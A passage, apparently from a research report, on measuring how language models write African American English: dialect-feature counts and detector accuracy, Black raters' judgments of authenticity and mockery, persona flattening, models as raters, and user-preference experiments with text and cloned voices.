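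For most companies, real examples are the best place to start. CORAAL's licence limits commercial use, and its interviews about subjects such as childhood are poor models for messages about refunds. A company could instead pay AAE speakers to write 50 replies of the kind its assistant gives, including some with no dialect features. It could then include a few at a time in the prompt, with an instruction to keep standard spelling. If the answers involve money or health, the same examples could guide a translation step, which should receive the user's question as well as the answer.

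De Timmerman and colleagues object to relying on prompts because it makes the people these systems already serve worst ask for equal treatment. They want models to respond to context without instructions. Their objection is fair for a chatbot whose users must type the request themselves, but it is weaker when the company writes the prompt and the user makes one choice during setup. A model that switched dialect without being asked would also bring back the problem of assuming who the user is.

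### Newer models and models that speak

None of these studies tested a leading model from late 2026. The most recent one, by De Timmerman and colleagues, used smaller commercial models from April 2025 and left flagship models to future work. The newest model to write any AAE in these studies was Gemini 3 Flash, which Wu and colleagues used to translate their mainstream English sentences back into the dialect. Current models may well do better. A company can check this in an afternoon by giving its chosen model the same 20 questions under each kind of prompt and showing the answers to AAE speakers.

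The studies also covered only text, so they provide little evidence about models that produce audio directly. Such a model could exaggerate an accent without any odd spellings appearing in the transcript, and a company that checked only the transcript would miss it.

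## Counting dialect features in model output

A company can catch the crudest mistakes in its assistant's wording by counting dialect features. Software finds each feature in a large batch of replies, calculates how often it occurs, and compares that rate with the rate among AAE speakers in similar conversations. The test is cheap, and the company can repeat it whenever the language model or the prompt changes. The result depends heavily on how well the software finds the features and whose speech the company uses for comparison.

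### Calculating a rate

Researchers mostly use one of two formulas. A turn is whatever one speaker says before the other one starts.

- Rate per 100 words = 100 × occurrences ÷ words
- Share of turns = turns containing the feature ÷ all turns

"Your bus be late on Fridays, but today it's on time" has one habitual "be" in 11 words, or 9.1 per 100 words. Nobody uses habitual "be" that often for long, but there is nothing wrong with the sentence. The rate only becomes informative when measured over hundreds of replies.

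Dialect density measures how often all the features occur in total. In *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English*, Johnson, Everson and colleagues (2022) calculated it by dividing the number of AAE features of sound and grammar by the number of words. They scored about three hours of CORAAL speech from 65 people by hand. Grammatical features averaged 2.9 per 100 words in Valdosta, Georgia, and 0.4 in Washington, DC. An assistant that used two grammatical features per 100 words would be below the Valdosta average but at five times the Washington average.

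*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) calculated dialect density for tweets from Southern California and found higher values in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.68). This correlation is across neighbourhoods, so it doesn't show that any particular sentence sounds right.

Dividing the number of missing copulas by the number of places where the speaker could have dropped the verb gives a fairer rate than dividing by the number of words, because an assistant that mostly says "I can help" and "you'll get a refund" rarely has an "is" or "are" to drop. Mojarad and Tang marked every such place in 1960s recordings from Washington and Detroit and noted whether the speaker dropped the verb.

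### Finding the features

The simplest detector is a search pattern. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) used several to help pick texts for a dataset. Its rule for habitual "be" ignores any "be" that follows another auxiliary verb or a preposition in the same clause, so it counts "He be eating" but not "Should he be eating?" It would also wrongly count "today it be on time", said of one bus on one day, because it does not test whether the meaning is habitual. The pattern for a missing copula looks for a pronoun followed by a word ending in "-ing", so it misses "He nice" and would wrongly count "they sing every Sunday".

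Other detectors learn from examples. Masis, Neal and colleagues (2022), in *Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties*, trained theirs on groups of nearly identical sentences. "I be out at my bus stop every day" has habitual "be", while "I'll be out at my bus stop every day" doesn't. Because the topic stays the same, the detector can't use it as a clue. Where a detector gives a probability instead of a yes or no, *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) adds up the probabilities, so a feature with a 70 per cent probability counts as 0.7 of an occurrence.

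A company can also use a language model to find the features. *Finding A Voice* had one translate each sentence into mainstream English and label the changes. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (Porwal, Rozet and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on habitual "be". Without examples, GPT-4o mini found 65 per cent of the cases and Llama 3 8B found 4 per cent. With a few examples in the prompt, they found 86 and 73 per cent. The models also tended to report a feature wherever the wording was non-standard. They labelled "Because he ain't been back to finish yet" as multiple negation, although it has only one negative. The researchers thought they had too little evidence to measure this tendency. If it is common, a caricature full of odd spellings would be counted as having dialect grammar it doesn't contain.

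De Timmerman and colleagues provide the clearest figures on detector errors. A trained linguist marked five features in 100 five-turn segments of conversation from CORAAL: habitual "be", the missing copula, multiple negation, a missing "-s" ("when he come down here"), and "is" or "was" with a plural subject ("what they was doing"). The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without its reasoning mode, and GPT-4.1 mini whether each segment contained each feature.

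The linguist found a missing "-s" in 14 segments. GPT-4.1 mini reported it in 61, including all 14. Three standard scores describe that result:

- Precision = correct reports ÷ all reports = 14 ÷ 61 = 0.23
- Recall = correct reports ÷ segments that contain the feature = 14 ÷ 14 = 1
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.37

Gemini with reasoning achieved a macro F1, the average F1 over the five features, of 0.84 using the researchers' prompt. It scored 0.91 using instructions it had written after being prompted not to report too many features. Without reasoning, Gemini's best score was 0.69, and GPT-4.1 mini's was 0.65. The detector that Masis and colleagues had trained on CORAAL scored 0.73. All these scores were calculated by taking one linguist's judgments as correct, and De Timmerman and colleagues had no AAE speaker available to check those judgments.

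F1 does not show whether a detector overcounts or undercounts a feature. The detector's total equals the true total multiplied by recall and divided by precision. GPT-4.1 mini's total for the missing "-s" was therefore more than four times too high. The Masis detector found six of the 14 segments and wrongly reported two others, so its total was eight. For habitual "be", it missed one segment and wrongly reported another, so its total was correct.

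Measuring these errors once on human speech and then correcting every later count won't work well if the assistant uses a feature less often than people do. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly reported a missing "-s" in 47 of the 86 segments that had none, so it might report one in about half of an assistant's conversations even if the assistant never dropped an "-s". The company needs to check a sample of its own assistant's replies by hand.

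### Comparing models with people

To see how much AAE the models would write, De Timmerman and colleagues had them continue the same 100 conversations. Each model saw the five turns, a note of who would speak next and a one-line summary of what that person actually said next. The summary kept the content roughly constant so that the responses would differ mainly in wording. The prompt did not mention dialect. Each of the three set-ups wrote 50 versions of the next turn in every conversation, or 5,000 per set-up.

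The researchers counted features with the Masis detector. Gemini with reasoning had been more accurate, but they did not use it because it would have been evaluating its own output. The detector found at least one of the five features in 14 per cent of the human turns, compared with 7.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, 7.1 per cent for Gemini without reasoning and 5.0 per cent for Gemini with reasoning.

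The comparison included only 100 human turns, so the human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 22 per cent. People probably did use more AAE than the models, but "twice as much" is a rough estimate.

| Feature | Earlier human turns (500, by hand) | Next human turn (100, by software) | Models' turns (by software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing copula | 6.4% | 6% | 2.0–3.2% |
| "Is" or "was" with plural | 6.2% | 5% | 1.9–2.5% |
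| Missing "-s" | 3.4% | About 0% | At most 0.1% |
| Habitual "be" | 2.8% | About 0% | At most 0.6% |
| Multiple negation | 2.4% | 3% | 0.9–2.7% |

The models seem to use habitual "be" about as often as people when compared only with the next human turn, but much less often when compared with the earlier turns. The detector is good at finding habitual "be", so the gap in the second comparison is probably real. The detector fails to find more than half of the missing "-s" endings, but even doubling the models' figure for these would leave it far below 3.4 per cent.

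The models also used AAE unevenly, which can't be seen from the averages. Gemini without reasoning used some in 56 of the 100 conversations, and the other two set-ups did so in fewer than 40. When features did appear, they were typically in two to four of the 50 versions of a conversation, but in a handful of conversations they were in 46 or more. An assistant like this could match the human average while using no AAE with most customers and a great deal with a few.

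Turn length also affects the comparison, because a longer turn has more room for a feature. GPT-4.1 mini's turns averaged 24 words, while Gemini's averaged 16 or 18 depending on the mode. GPT-4.1 mini narrowly had the highest share of turns with AAE, but Gemini without reasoning used more AAE after adjusting for length. A company should calculate both the share of turns and the length-adjusted rate if its assistant is wordier than the people it is compared with.

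De Timmerman and colleagues also used a score called Self-BLEU to measure how much the 50 versions of a turn resembled one another. BLEU was designed for machine translation and measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a reference text. For example, "He be late on Fridays" and "He be late on Mondays" share three of their four two-word sequences. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) adapted BLEU by scoring each generated text against all the others and averaging the results, so a higher Self-BLEU means less variety.

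GPT-4.1 mini had a Self-BLEU score of 0.84, Gemini with reasoning 0.82 and Gemini without reasoning 0.71. These figures make GPT-4.1 mini the least diverse, although De Timmerman and colleagues describe Gemini with reasoning that way. Some of the repetition comes from the shared summary, and there was only one human version of each turn, so there is no human score for comparison. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) reports that some researchers found Self-BLEU poor at detecting models whose output had collapsed into repetition. The metric may still help identify an assistant that uses the same AAE phrase in every apology.

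Finally, the linguist compared 200 pairs of turns without knowing which model had written which, and chose the more natural and fitting continuation in each pair. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4.1 mini won 76 per cent of its comparisons with Gemini without reasoning and 72 per cent with Gemini with reasoning. The two Gemini modes did not differ significantly. The longer turn won 72 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, so part of GPT-4.1 mini's lead may be due to a preference for longer turns. These ratings are weak evidence of authenticity, because the linguist is not an AAE speaker and never compared the models' turns with the real ones.

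### How often people use habitual "be"

The hand counts give a baseline for ordinary use of AAE. Habitual "be" occurred in 14 of the 500 human turns, or 2.8 per cent. An assistant that used it in every turn would use it about 36 times as often as these speakers did. It would also sound unlike them in the 37 segments where they used none of the five features.

If the assistant instead matched the human rate, it would use habitual "be" an average of 0.56 times in a 20-reply conversation. If each reply had the same independent chance of containing one, 57 per cent of such conversations would contain none. A customer who had switched AAE on might reasonably wonder whether the setting worked. The company might decide to have the assistant use somewhat more AAE than the interviews contain, but it should then describe that as a design choice, not as a match with real speech.

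The same arithmetic can be used to work out how many replies a test needs. An assistant that used habitual "be" at exactly the same rate as people would still have about a 6 per cent chance of producing none in 100 replies. Real speakers use dialect features in clusters, which makes such gaps more likely. A count of zero in a small test is therefore weak evidence of a mismatch, but a count of 50 in 100 replies would be a clear sign of caricature.

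### Models told to write AAE

Models make a different kind of error when the prompt names the dialect. Dunlap and McCoy compared the output of three models with 109,234 sentences from CORAAL and about 110,000 tweets that were probably in AAE. They had each model write 1,000 life-story interviews and asked for 187,500 tweets, then used software to search for seven grammatical features. The table gives some of the results per 10,000 sentences.

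| Feature | Text | People | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | Interviews | 30 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Multiple negation | Interviews | 515 | 231 | 23 | 188 |
| "Ain't" | Interviews | 85 | 159 | 0.7 | 254 |
| Completive "done" | Interviews | 11 | 2 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Habitual "be" | Tweets | 44 | 4 | 88 | 36 |
| "Ain't" | Tweets | 242 | 881 | 116 | 202 |

GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" about a third as often as people did in interviews, but twice as often as people did in tweets. Testing it only on tweets would have led to the wrong conclusion about longer speech. People's own usage also varied between the two settings. They used "ain't" nearly three times as often in tweets as in interviews.

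Adding the features together would hide some of these errors. In its interviews, GPT-4o mini dropped the copula 633 times per 10,000 sentences, compared with 355 for people, but it almost never used two other features, one of them "ain't". Its total for habitual "be", multiple negation, "ain't" and the missing copula was about two-thirds of the human total, which looks like moderate underuse.

The figures need some caution. Dunlap and McCoy report that their software labelled 99 per cent of sentences correctly for habitual "be" in a hand-checked sample of about 500. If the sample used habitual "be" as often as people do, it would contain only one or two cases, so a program that never found any would score about as well. Llama 3's interview sentences were also longer than people's, averaging 73 characters against 60, so its underuse per word was probably worse than the table suggests.

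Dunlap and McCoy also looked at which subjects came before each feature. People said "everybody be" and "people be" in the interviews, and none of the models did. Gemma 2 wrote "ain't" after "it" roughly eight times as often as people did. Dunlap and McCoy describe such mismatches as misuse, but an unusual choice of subject isn't necessarily ungrammatical. Some of the gaps could be due to chance, because Gemma 2's interviews contained only about 29 habitual "be"s in total.

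Counting dialect features would not have caught the stereotypes in the models' life stories. The stories were also surprisingly cheerful. On a scale from -1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), people's sentences averaged 0.135 and GPT-4o mini's averaged 0.260. Llama 3 (0.160) and Gemma 2 (0.146) scored only slightly higher than people. Dunlap and McCoy thought the positive tone made the stories more melodramatic, with stock characters and lessons learnt. This may be partly because the models were asked for one long life story, whereas the people in CORAAL were answering questions.

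### What a count leaves out

An assistant can use dialect features at the right rates and still break the rules of AAE. If it used "be" in 2.8 per cent of its turns but always for single events, a pattern search would miss the error, but any fluent speaker would notice it. Habitual "be" is rare enough that someone who knows the grammar can read every case the software finds, even in a test of several thousand replies.

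A text count also misses most of the dialect features people hear. In four of the five places that Johnson and colleagues studied, sound features outnumbered grammatical ones, by about 20 to one in Washington. CORAAL's transcribers used mostly standard spelling, so the text doesn't show dropped consonants or a stressed "BIN".

Software can look for dropped consonants in the audio, but even people often disagree about them. Two annotators judged 2,714 words for Mojarad and Tang and agreed only 60 per cent of the time on whether the speaker had dropped the final consonant. The software agreed with one annotator 64 per cent of the time and with the other 41 per cent. A count of these features in a synthetic voice would be too unreliable to use for setting a target. None of these methods counts intonation.

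Grammar counts also leave out idiom. Fleisig and colleagues' guide for their annotators includes distinctive words such as "saditty", for someone who puts on airs, and "kitchen", for the hair at the nape of the neck. A word search would find "saditty" easily but would not separate this sense of "kitchen" from the room. Counts even more rarely include how a speaker teases, softens bad news or tells a story.

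Interviews also distort the target rate, because people describing their childhood have more reason to use habitual "be" than someone explaining a refund. Recordings of AAE speakers answering the assistant's customer questions would be a closer comparison. Fifty such replies might be plenty for a prompt, but at the interview rate they would contain only one or two habitual "be"s. The company would need several hundred replies, from speakers of the age and region it has in mind, to set a target for that feature.

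## Asking Black raters about authenticity, mockery and flattening

People who know the dialect have to judge whether an assistant's replies sound like a person or like someone doing an impression, because counting dialect features can't show this. Sandoval and colleagues asked 228 Black Americans to make this judgment in the second half of their study, separately from their survey about when AI tools should use AAE.

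The raters made 8,654 judgments of 1,357 short texts. Each text began with real words from a CORAAL interview, a tweet or, for comparison, a National Public Radio interview in mainstream English. A highlighted continuation followed, either from the same person or from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral, and nobody told the raters which.

The raters scored six statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was about whether the continuation was coherent, and another was about whether it sounded like something a white American would say. The table gives the average scores for the other four.

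| Statement | Texts | People | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains AAE features | Interviews | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Contains AAE features | Tweets | -0.57 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Sounds like a Black American | Interviews | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sounds like a Black American | Tweets | -0.30 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Makes fun of Black speech | Interviews | -0.88 | -0.57 | -0.46 | -0.74 |
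| Makes fun of Black speech | Tweets | -0.79 | -0.57 | 0.14 | -0.20 |
| Would offend me from a chatbot | Interviews | -0.78 | -0.86 | -0.53 | -0.86 |
| Would offend me from a chatbot | Tweets | -0.96 | -0.57 | -0.07 | -0.55 |

Sandoval and colleagues concluded from these scores that the models' AAE was about as authentic as real speech, which surprised them. However, the raters saw the models near their best, because the team had tried prompts without real examples and dropped them when the models refused or failed to follow the conversation.

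### Scoring higher than real speakers

GPT-4o mini scored a full point higher than the real interviewees for AAE features, but the questions can't distinguish very good AAE from overdone AAE. Someone who says "I went to school over there" is speaking authentically, but a reader has little reason to agree strongly that it sounds like a Black American, and much more reason when a text is full of "ain't" and "you feel me". The scores therefore partly measure how conspicuous the dialect is, so a caricature can also score high.

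Sandoval and colleagues accept part of this. They write that if the real speech contains the right amount of AAE, some speakers could find the models' output excessive, and that a transcript may not capture all the ways people use AAE.

The transcripts used mostly standard spelling, which probably helped the models because it hid the speakers' pronunciation, while the models could write "fo'" and "lookin'". Some transcripts also marked laughter, which the researchers think may have made real speech look awkward. Length may have mattered too, since the models could write up to 125 words and an interviewee's whole answer needed only 20 to qualify. A fairer test for a voice assistant would have one AAE speaker record both the real and the generated continuations, so that raters heard the same accent in each.

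The real tweets are also a poor standard of comparison, because raters tended to disagree that they contained AAE features. Raters gave them -0.57, almost the same as the -0.55 they gave real speech from the radio interviews. Outscoring the tweets therefore shows only that a model did better than texts the raters tended not to recognise as AAE.

A better question would let raters say whether a reply has too little, about the right amount or too much AAE for the situation. A model could then no longer raise its score just by adding more.

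The mockery scores give some reason to suspect the models of exaggeration. In all six comparisons on AAE texts, the models' average score was closer to "mocking" than the people's, though only one of the differences, Llama's on tweets, was statistically significant. On the radio texts, all three models scored slightly lower for mockery than the people did, so the raters were not simply harder on machine writing.

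The other five pairs may still differ. Mixtral's tweets scored 0.59 points higher for mockery than the real ones on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sandoval and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many of them, and they note that it is conservative. It is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it also makes a finding of "no difference" more likely, and that finding favoured the models. To claim equality, a company would have to decide beforehand how large a gap matters and then show that the true gap is smaller. The margins printed beside the study's averages can't settle this, because some are wider than a five-point scale allows.

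### The replies behind the averages

Mixtral wrote one of the texts that received the strongest possible rating for mockery. The model was continuing an interview that had turned to drugs in the neighbourhood, and it wrote as someone who had struggled to concentrate but kept their grades up. It ended with the moral that where you are going matters more than where you are from. It respelled many small words, such as "tuh" for "to", "mah" for "my" and "dat" for "that".

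Llama received the same rating for a text with almost no odd spelling. The speaker in the text had grown up in tough neighbourhoods, saw beauty in the struggle, wanted to build an empire and loved a school for its "resilience". A filter that rejected phonetic respelling would miss this text, though it would catch Mixtral's.

The rating of GPT-4o mini's example is harder to explain. The speaker praises a school where the teachers "be lookin' out for the kids", which is a correct use of habitual "be", but the rater strongly agreed that the example would be offensive from a chatbot. The rater may have objected to the cheerful tone, the slang, or the idea of a chatbot talking like this at all.

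Sandoval and colleagues published these examples themselves and warn that an acceptable average does not mean every output was acceptable. They argue that the benefits of including AAE would outweigh the risks if developers added safeguards. That may be true of the technology as a whole, but customers read individual replies. If a random 2 per cent of an assistant's replies were mocking, about a third of customers would get at least one in their first 20.

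The study also can't show whether other Black readers would have agreed about these texts. Raters answered six questions about each text they read, so the 8,654 answers represent about 1,440 readings. These were spread over 1,357 texts, so nearly every text had only one reader.

### Measuring caricature

Raters can say that a text feels like a caricature, but they can't read every reply a company generates. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a measure that software can calculate. The paper defines a caricature as a portrayal that makes its subject recognizable (individuation) and also exaggerates the features that set the subject apart. Individuation alone is harmless, because an assistant with AAE switched on should differ from one without it.

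One test of individuation had GPT-4 write 100 comments on a topic as a member of a particular group and 100 as just "a person". A program was trained on 80 per cent of the comments to tell the two sets apart, then tested on the rest. If the program did no better than chance, the portrayal was not a caricature.

Exaggeration takes more steps. The researchers also had GPT-4 write as the group member with no topic at all. They found the words that distinguished those texts from the generic comments on the topic, and used them to draw a line in an embedding space, where software represents texts as lists of numbers and places similar meanings close together. One end of the line stands for the group and the other for the topic. The score shows how far towards the group's end the replies lie:

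- Exaggeration = (R − T) ÷ (P − T)

R is the average similarity of the replies to the group's end of the line, T is the same average for the generic comments on the topic, and P is the average for the group member writing without a topic. The score is (R − T) ÷ (P − T). Suppose that for questions about phone bills T is −0.3, P is 0.5 and R is 0.1. The score is then 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5, so the replies are halfway between discussing the bill and talking about being Black.

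In simulated posts to an online forum, the Black persona had one of the five highest exaggeration scores of the 15 personas tested, alongside the nonbinary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative ones. It was not among the top five in simulated interviews. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced the most caricature, and scores fell as topics became more specific. This is more encouraging for companies whose assistants answer narrow questions about refunds than for those whose assistants chat.

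The measure would need adjusting for dialect. If "ain't" is one of the words it uses to represent the group, a good AAE reply about a bill will score as exaggerated because of its grammar. A company could also score real AAE speakers' replies to the same questions and compare the assistant's scores with theirs.

A low score doesn't rule out stereotyping either. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's portrayal of a woman scored low even though it had her praising her new vacuum cleaner. Raters who are asked only about mockery or offence can also miss flattering stereotypes. Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers separately about stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension. ChatGPT's ordinary replies to non-standard varieties did worse than its replies to standard ones on all three, by 19, 25 and 15 per cent respectively. Sandoval's six statements covered none of the three.

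### Flattening across many replies

An assistant whose replies each pass every test so far can still flatten Black people by giving them all the same history and opinions. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes erasure, in which a group disappears from what models write, from stereotyping, in which the group appears only as a type. All of these patterns are visible only across many outputs.

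Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) made the most thorough comparison of models with people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*. They chose 16 identities, including "Black person", "Black man" and "Black woman". For each identity, 100 people who had it answered questions as themselves, and 100 people who didn't answered as they imagined such a person would. Four models then wrote 100 answers per question in the same role. The questions included what life is like for that group in America and the participant's opinions on subjects such as healthcare.

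The first of two problems the researchers tested for was misportrayal, where a model's answers are closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to what its members say about themselves. The models most consistently misportrayed white, nonbinary and visually impaired personas, not Black ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people seldom mention being white, so much of the text that does mention it comes from others.

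The second was flattening, where the results were much more consistent. The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five positions on a scale, such as conservative to liberal.

Those models date from 2023, but newer ones have the same fault. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, collected self-descriptions from 126 Americans, 28 of them Black, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same six questions in character. They measured variety by comparing every text with every other:

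- Diversity = the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of texts

When the prompt gave only a race, the Black personas scored 1.388 for variety, against 1.878 for the Black participants, and the white personas scored 1.684, against 1.917 for the white participants. The models thus lost about 26 per cent of the variety among Black people and 12 per cent of that among white people. The percentages are safer to use than the scores, which are nearly twice the maximum the published formula allows, presumably because of unstated scaling.

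The words also differed, which a company can check in an afternoon by counting them. Those that most distinguished the Black personas from the white ones included "Atlanta", "resilience", "justice", "uplift" and "jazz". For the Black participants, they included "skills", "career", "tech" and "analytical". *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) also identifies "resilience", which Llama's speaker admired, as typical of models' Black personas.

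Prompts can reduce these problems but not remove them. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that using a name or an interview format lowered the share of personas with such words. Wang and colleagues gave models names such as Darnell Pierre and Imani Pierre instead of the labels "Black man" and "Black woman". The models' answers were then often closer to those of Black participants, but not when Llama 2 answered as a Black man.

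They also tried raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random. At the highest temperature they tried, its wording varied more than people's, but only because it had begun to write gibberish. Its range of meanings was still narrower. A company that measures only word overlap, as Self-BLEU does, could mistake this for an improvement.

How much variety an assistant needs depends on its use. A single assistant is supposed to sound like the same character every day, so it is fairer to compare it with one speaker answering 100 customers than with 100 different speakers. A comparison with many speakers makes sense when a company offers several Black personas, or when its assistant writes stories, lessons or examples about Black people.

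Researchers need to check that people wrote the human texts themselves. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues began with 141 participants and removed 15 after checking for pasted or machine-written answers.

### Choosing raters and reporting their disagreements

Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience with, which supports using only Black raters. Black raters may also be more alert to insults. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did.

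Most people on a panel that mirrors the US population would not be Black. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) lists ratings for 1,500 possibly offensive comments. Every comment had a rating from at least one white person, but only 1,003 had one from a Black person.

Not all Black raters speak AAE, and Sandoval's raters only had to be familiar with it. They could also identify as African, Caribbean or mixed, if they were American and had spent most of their childhood in the United States. That is a reasonable panel for asking whether Black Americans would feel mocked, but fluent speakers should judge whether a "be" is in the right place.

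The annotation form for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* is a good model. Before seeing the first text, raters state whether they identify as AAE speakers, which region's AAE they know best and how familiar they are with written AAE. They then rate how natural the original tweets and the machine versions are, with "unnatural or sounds imitated" as one possible answer. A company could also ask for raters' ages, and recruit most heavily among the people its assistant is meant to resemble and those who will use it.

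These raters will disagree, and an average score hides their disagreement. If 20 people rate one reply for mockery, and 12 strongly disagree that it is mocking, four disagree and four strongly agree, the average is -1.0. That is better than the -0.88 that the real interviewees received, even though a fifth of the raters think the reply is making fun of them.

A company should therefore have several people rate each text and report the share who chose each answer. It should show the results separately for AAE speakers and other Black raters, and for regions and age groups with enough raters. If older Southerners dislike a phrase that younger people in Detroit accept, the assistant may be using it with the wrong customers. If the disagreement isn't related to dialect, region or age, the raters' written reasons may explain it. Asking some people to rate the same text again a week later would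 show how much of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent.

If four of 20 raters object to a reply, their objections should be taken seriously, but they don't by themselves show that the reply is bad, because some raters will object to real Black speech. The transcribed interviews scored significantly higher for mockery than the radio texts did, although nobody in them was mocking anyone. The share of raters who object to the assistant's replies should therefore be compared with the share who object to real people's replies mixed in among them.

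### Language models as raters

The evidence is mostly against replacing Black raters with a language model, although a model costs far less than paying several people to read each text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in AAE as less professional in tone than mainstream versions and less likely to come from an educated speaker, and 18 rated them as more toxic. Using a model with these biases to judge an assistant's responses would push the assistant back towards mainstream English.

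Models' ratings of what is offensive also tend to be closer to white raters' than to Black raters'. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) found this when it compared GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama with human annotators on several datasets. Earlier studies had each used only one dataset and had contradicted one another. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues found a related bias when they asked 193 people and five open models about 50 identity groups. The models rated marginalised groups, including Black women, more negatively than the people did.

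Wang and colleagues offer the best case for using a model in place of people. They asked people and models whether short messages, one of them in AAE, were toxic, and the models' answers were not consistently closer to outsiders' answers than to the group's own. The researchers think that replacing people may be acceptable for some labelling tasks that would otherwise cost too much. But the models' answers still varied less than people's. A company could ask a model the same question 100 times, in 100 Black personas, and get an apparent consensus that would probably leave out the views of the four raters in 20 who felt mocked.

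A model is more useful for deciding which replies people should read first. It can sort thousands of them and pass the most suspicious ones to Black raters. The raters also need to read a random sample of the replies it cleared, because otherwise nobody would find out what it had missed.

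## Testing how Black users respond to assistants that use the dialect

Black raters may find an assistant's AAE authentic and still prefer one that answers in mainstream English. Two experiments from 2025 compared the two directly, and AAE speakers preferred mainstream wording in both. One experiment also tested speech, and its participants liked a Black voice. These results suggest that Black users may want the voice without the dialect, but both experiments used AAE written by language models, and neither let people hold a live conversation.

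### The same conversations as text and speech

For *Finding A Voice*, Sarah Finch and colleagues at Emory University started with 100 conversations that a language model had written. The conversations were ten turns long, with 20 each about customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship. Because the conversations were fixed, every version of the chatbot conveyed the same content.

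The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o translate the chatbot's lines into AAE at three strengths, and left the user's lines unchanged. The lightest version had to stay close to mainstream English, the medium one had to mix it with AAE, and the heaviest had to be difficult for people unfamiliar with AAE to understand. The prompt described the speaker as a middle-aged woman and included no examples of real AAE.

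Twelve university students rated the text. All had grown up around AAE and still used it often in at least three settings, such as with parents, with friends or at work. They read each chatbot's conversation next to the original and scored it on five-point scales. Mainstream English scored higher on every measure, and substantially higher on trustworthiness and on how well the chatbot's way of speaking suited its role.

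The lighter AAE generally scored above the midpoint for warmth, trust, understanding and ease of conversation, and the raters found light and medium AAE about as inoffensive as mainstream English. Scores fell as the AAE got heavier.

Some of the replies would put off almost anyone, so a student might dislike the tutor without having anything against AAE. In one conversation a student needed help with maths, and the mainstream tutor asked where the trouble was. Claude's light version began "Baby, I know how that math can be rough sometimes", although the prompt included a warning against terms as informal as "baby". Its heavy version offered to "peep what you been doin wit dem numbers". Llama's heavy version started its advice with "Fust t'ing, take yo' time".

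Finch and colleagues also had Claude label the dialect features in half of the replies. At the highest strength, the chatbots averaged more than three phonetic changes per turn, such as "wit" for "with". This respelling was the main difference between the heaviest AAE and the rest, and the researchers think it made the heaviest versions exaggerated and offensive.

Claude's medium and heavy versions also used dialect grammar densely, with nearly two changes of sentence structure per turn. In the CORAAL conversations that De Timmerman and colleagues studied, five grammatical features together appeared about 0.2 times per turn. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Claude looked for more than 30 features of several kinds and the chatbots' turns may have been longer, but few people use dialect grammar as often as these chatbots did.

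None of the models captured the middle-aged woman well. Raters commented that most of the AAE sounded like a young man's.

For the spoken version, the researchers kept Claude's text and used a system called F5 to clone the voice of a woman from CORAAL's Atlanta interviews. The cloned voice read the mainstream wording and all three strengths of AAE. For comparison, a voice with a standard American accent read the mainstream wording. Eight students rated the results.

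The Black voice with mainstream wording did best. It modestly beat the standard voice on how well the chatbot seemed to understand the user, how comfortable it would be to talk to, how similar it seemed to the rater, how well it suited its role and whether the rater would prefer it. Listeners found the Black voice slightly more natural but less clear. The Black voice still scored higher than the standard voice for warmth, similarity and preference when it used light AAE, but it scored lower on most measures when it used heavy AAE.

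The light AAE chatbot differed from the standard one in both voice and wording, so its gains may have come entirely from the Black voice. Comparing the four chatbots that shared that voice isolates the effect of wording, and the one with mainstream wording did best overall. The text and speech results therefore largely agree about wording, but speech also let the researchers make the chatbot sound Black without changing its words.

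The Black voice may also have been compared with a less appealing alternative than the AAE text was, because a standard American accent signals a group of people more clearly than mainstream text does, and these raters may not have felt part of that group. The Black voice also had none of the odd spellings and pet names in the AAE text.

But there was only one voice of each kind. The Black voice came from someone talking in an interview, while the standard one came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Raters may simply have liked the woman from Atlanta, or preferred conversational speech to reading aloud.

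The person talking to the chatbot also had a standard American voice and used mainstream English. Many AAE speakers would use less of the dialect with someone who speaks that way, as the teenager Foxy Boston did with a white interviewer, so even well-made AAE could have sounded out of place to the students.

### Deciding whether to rely on the assistant

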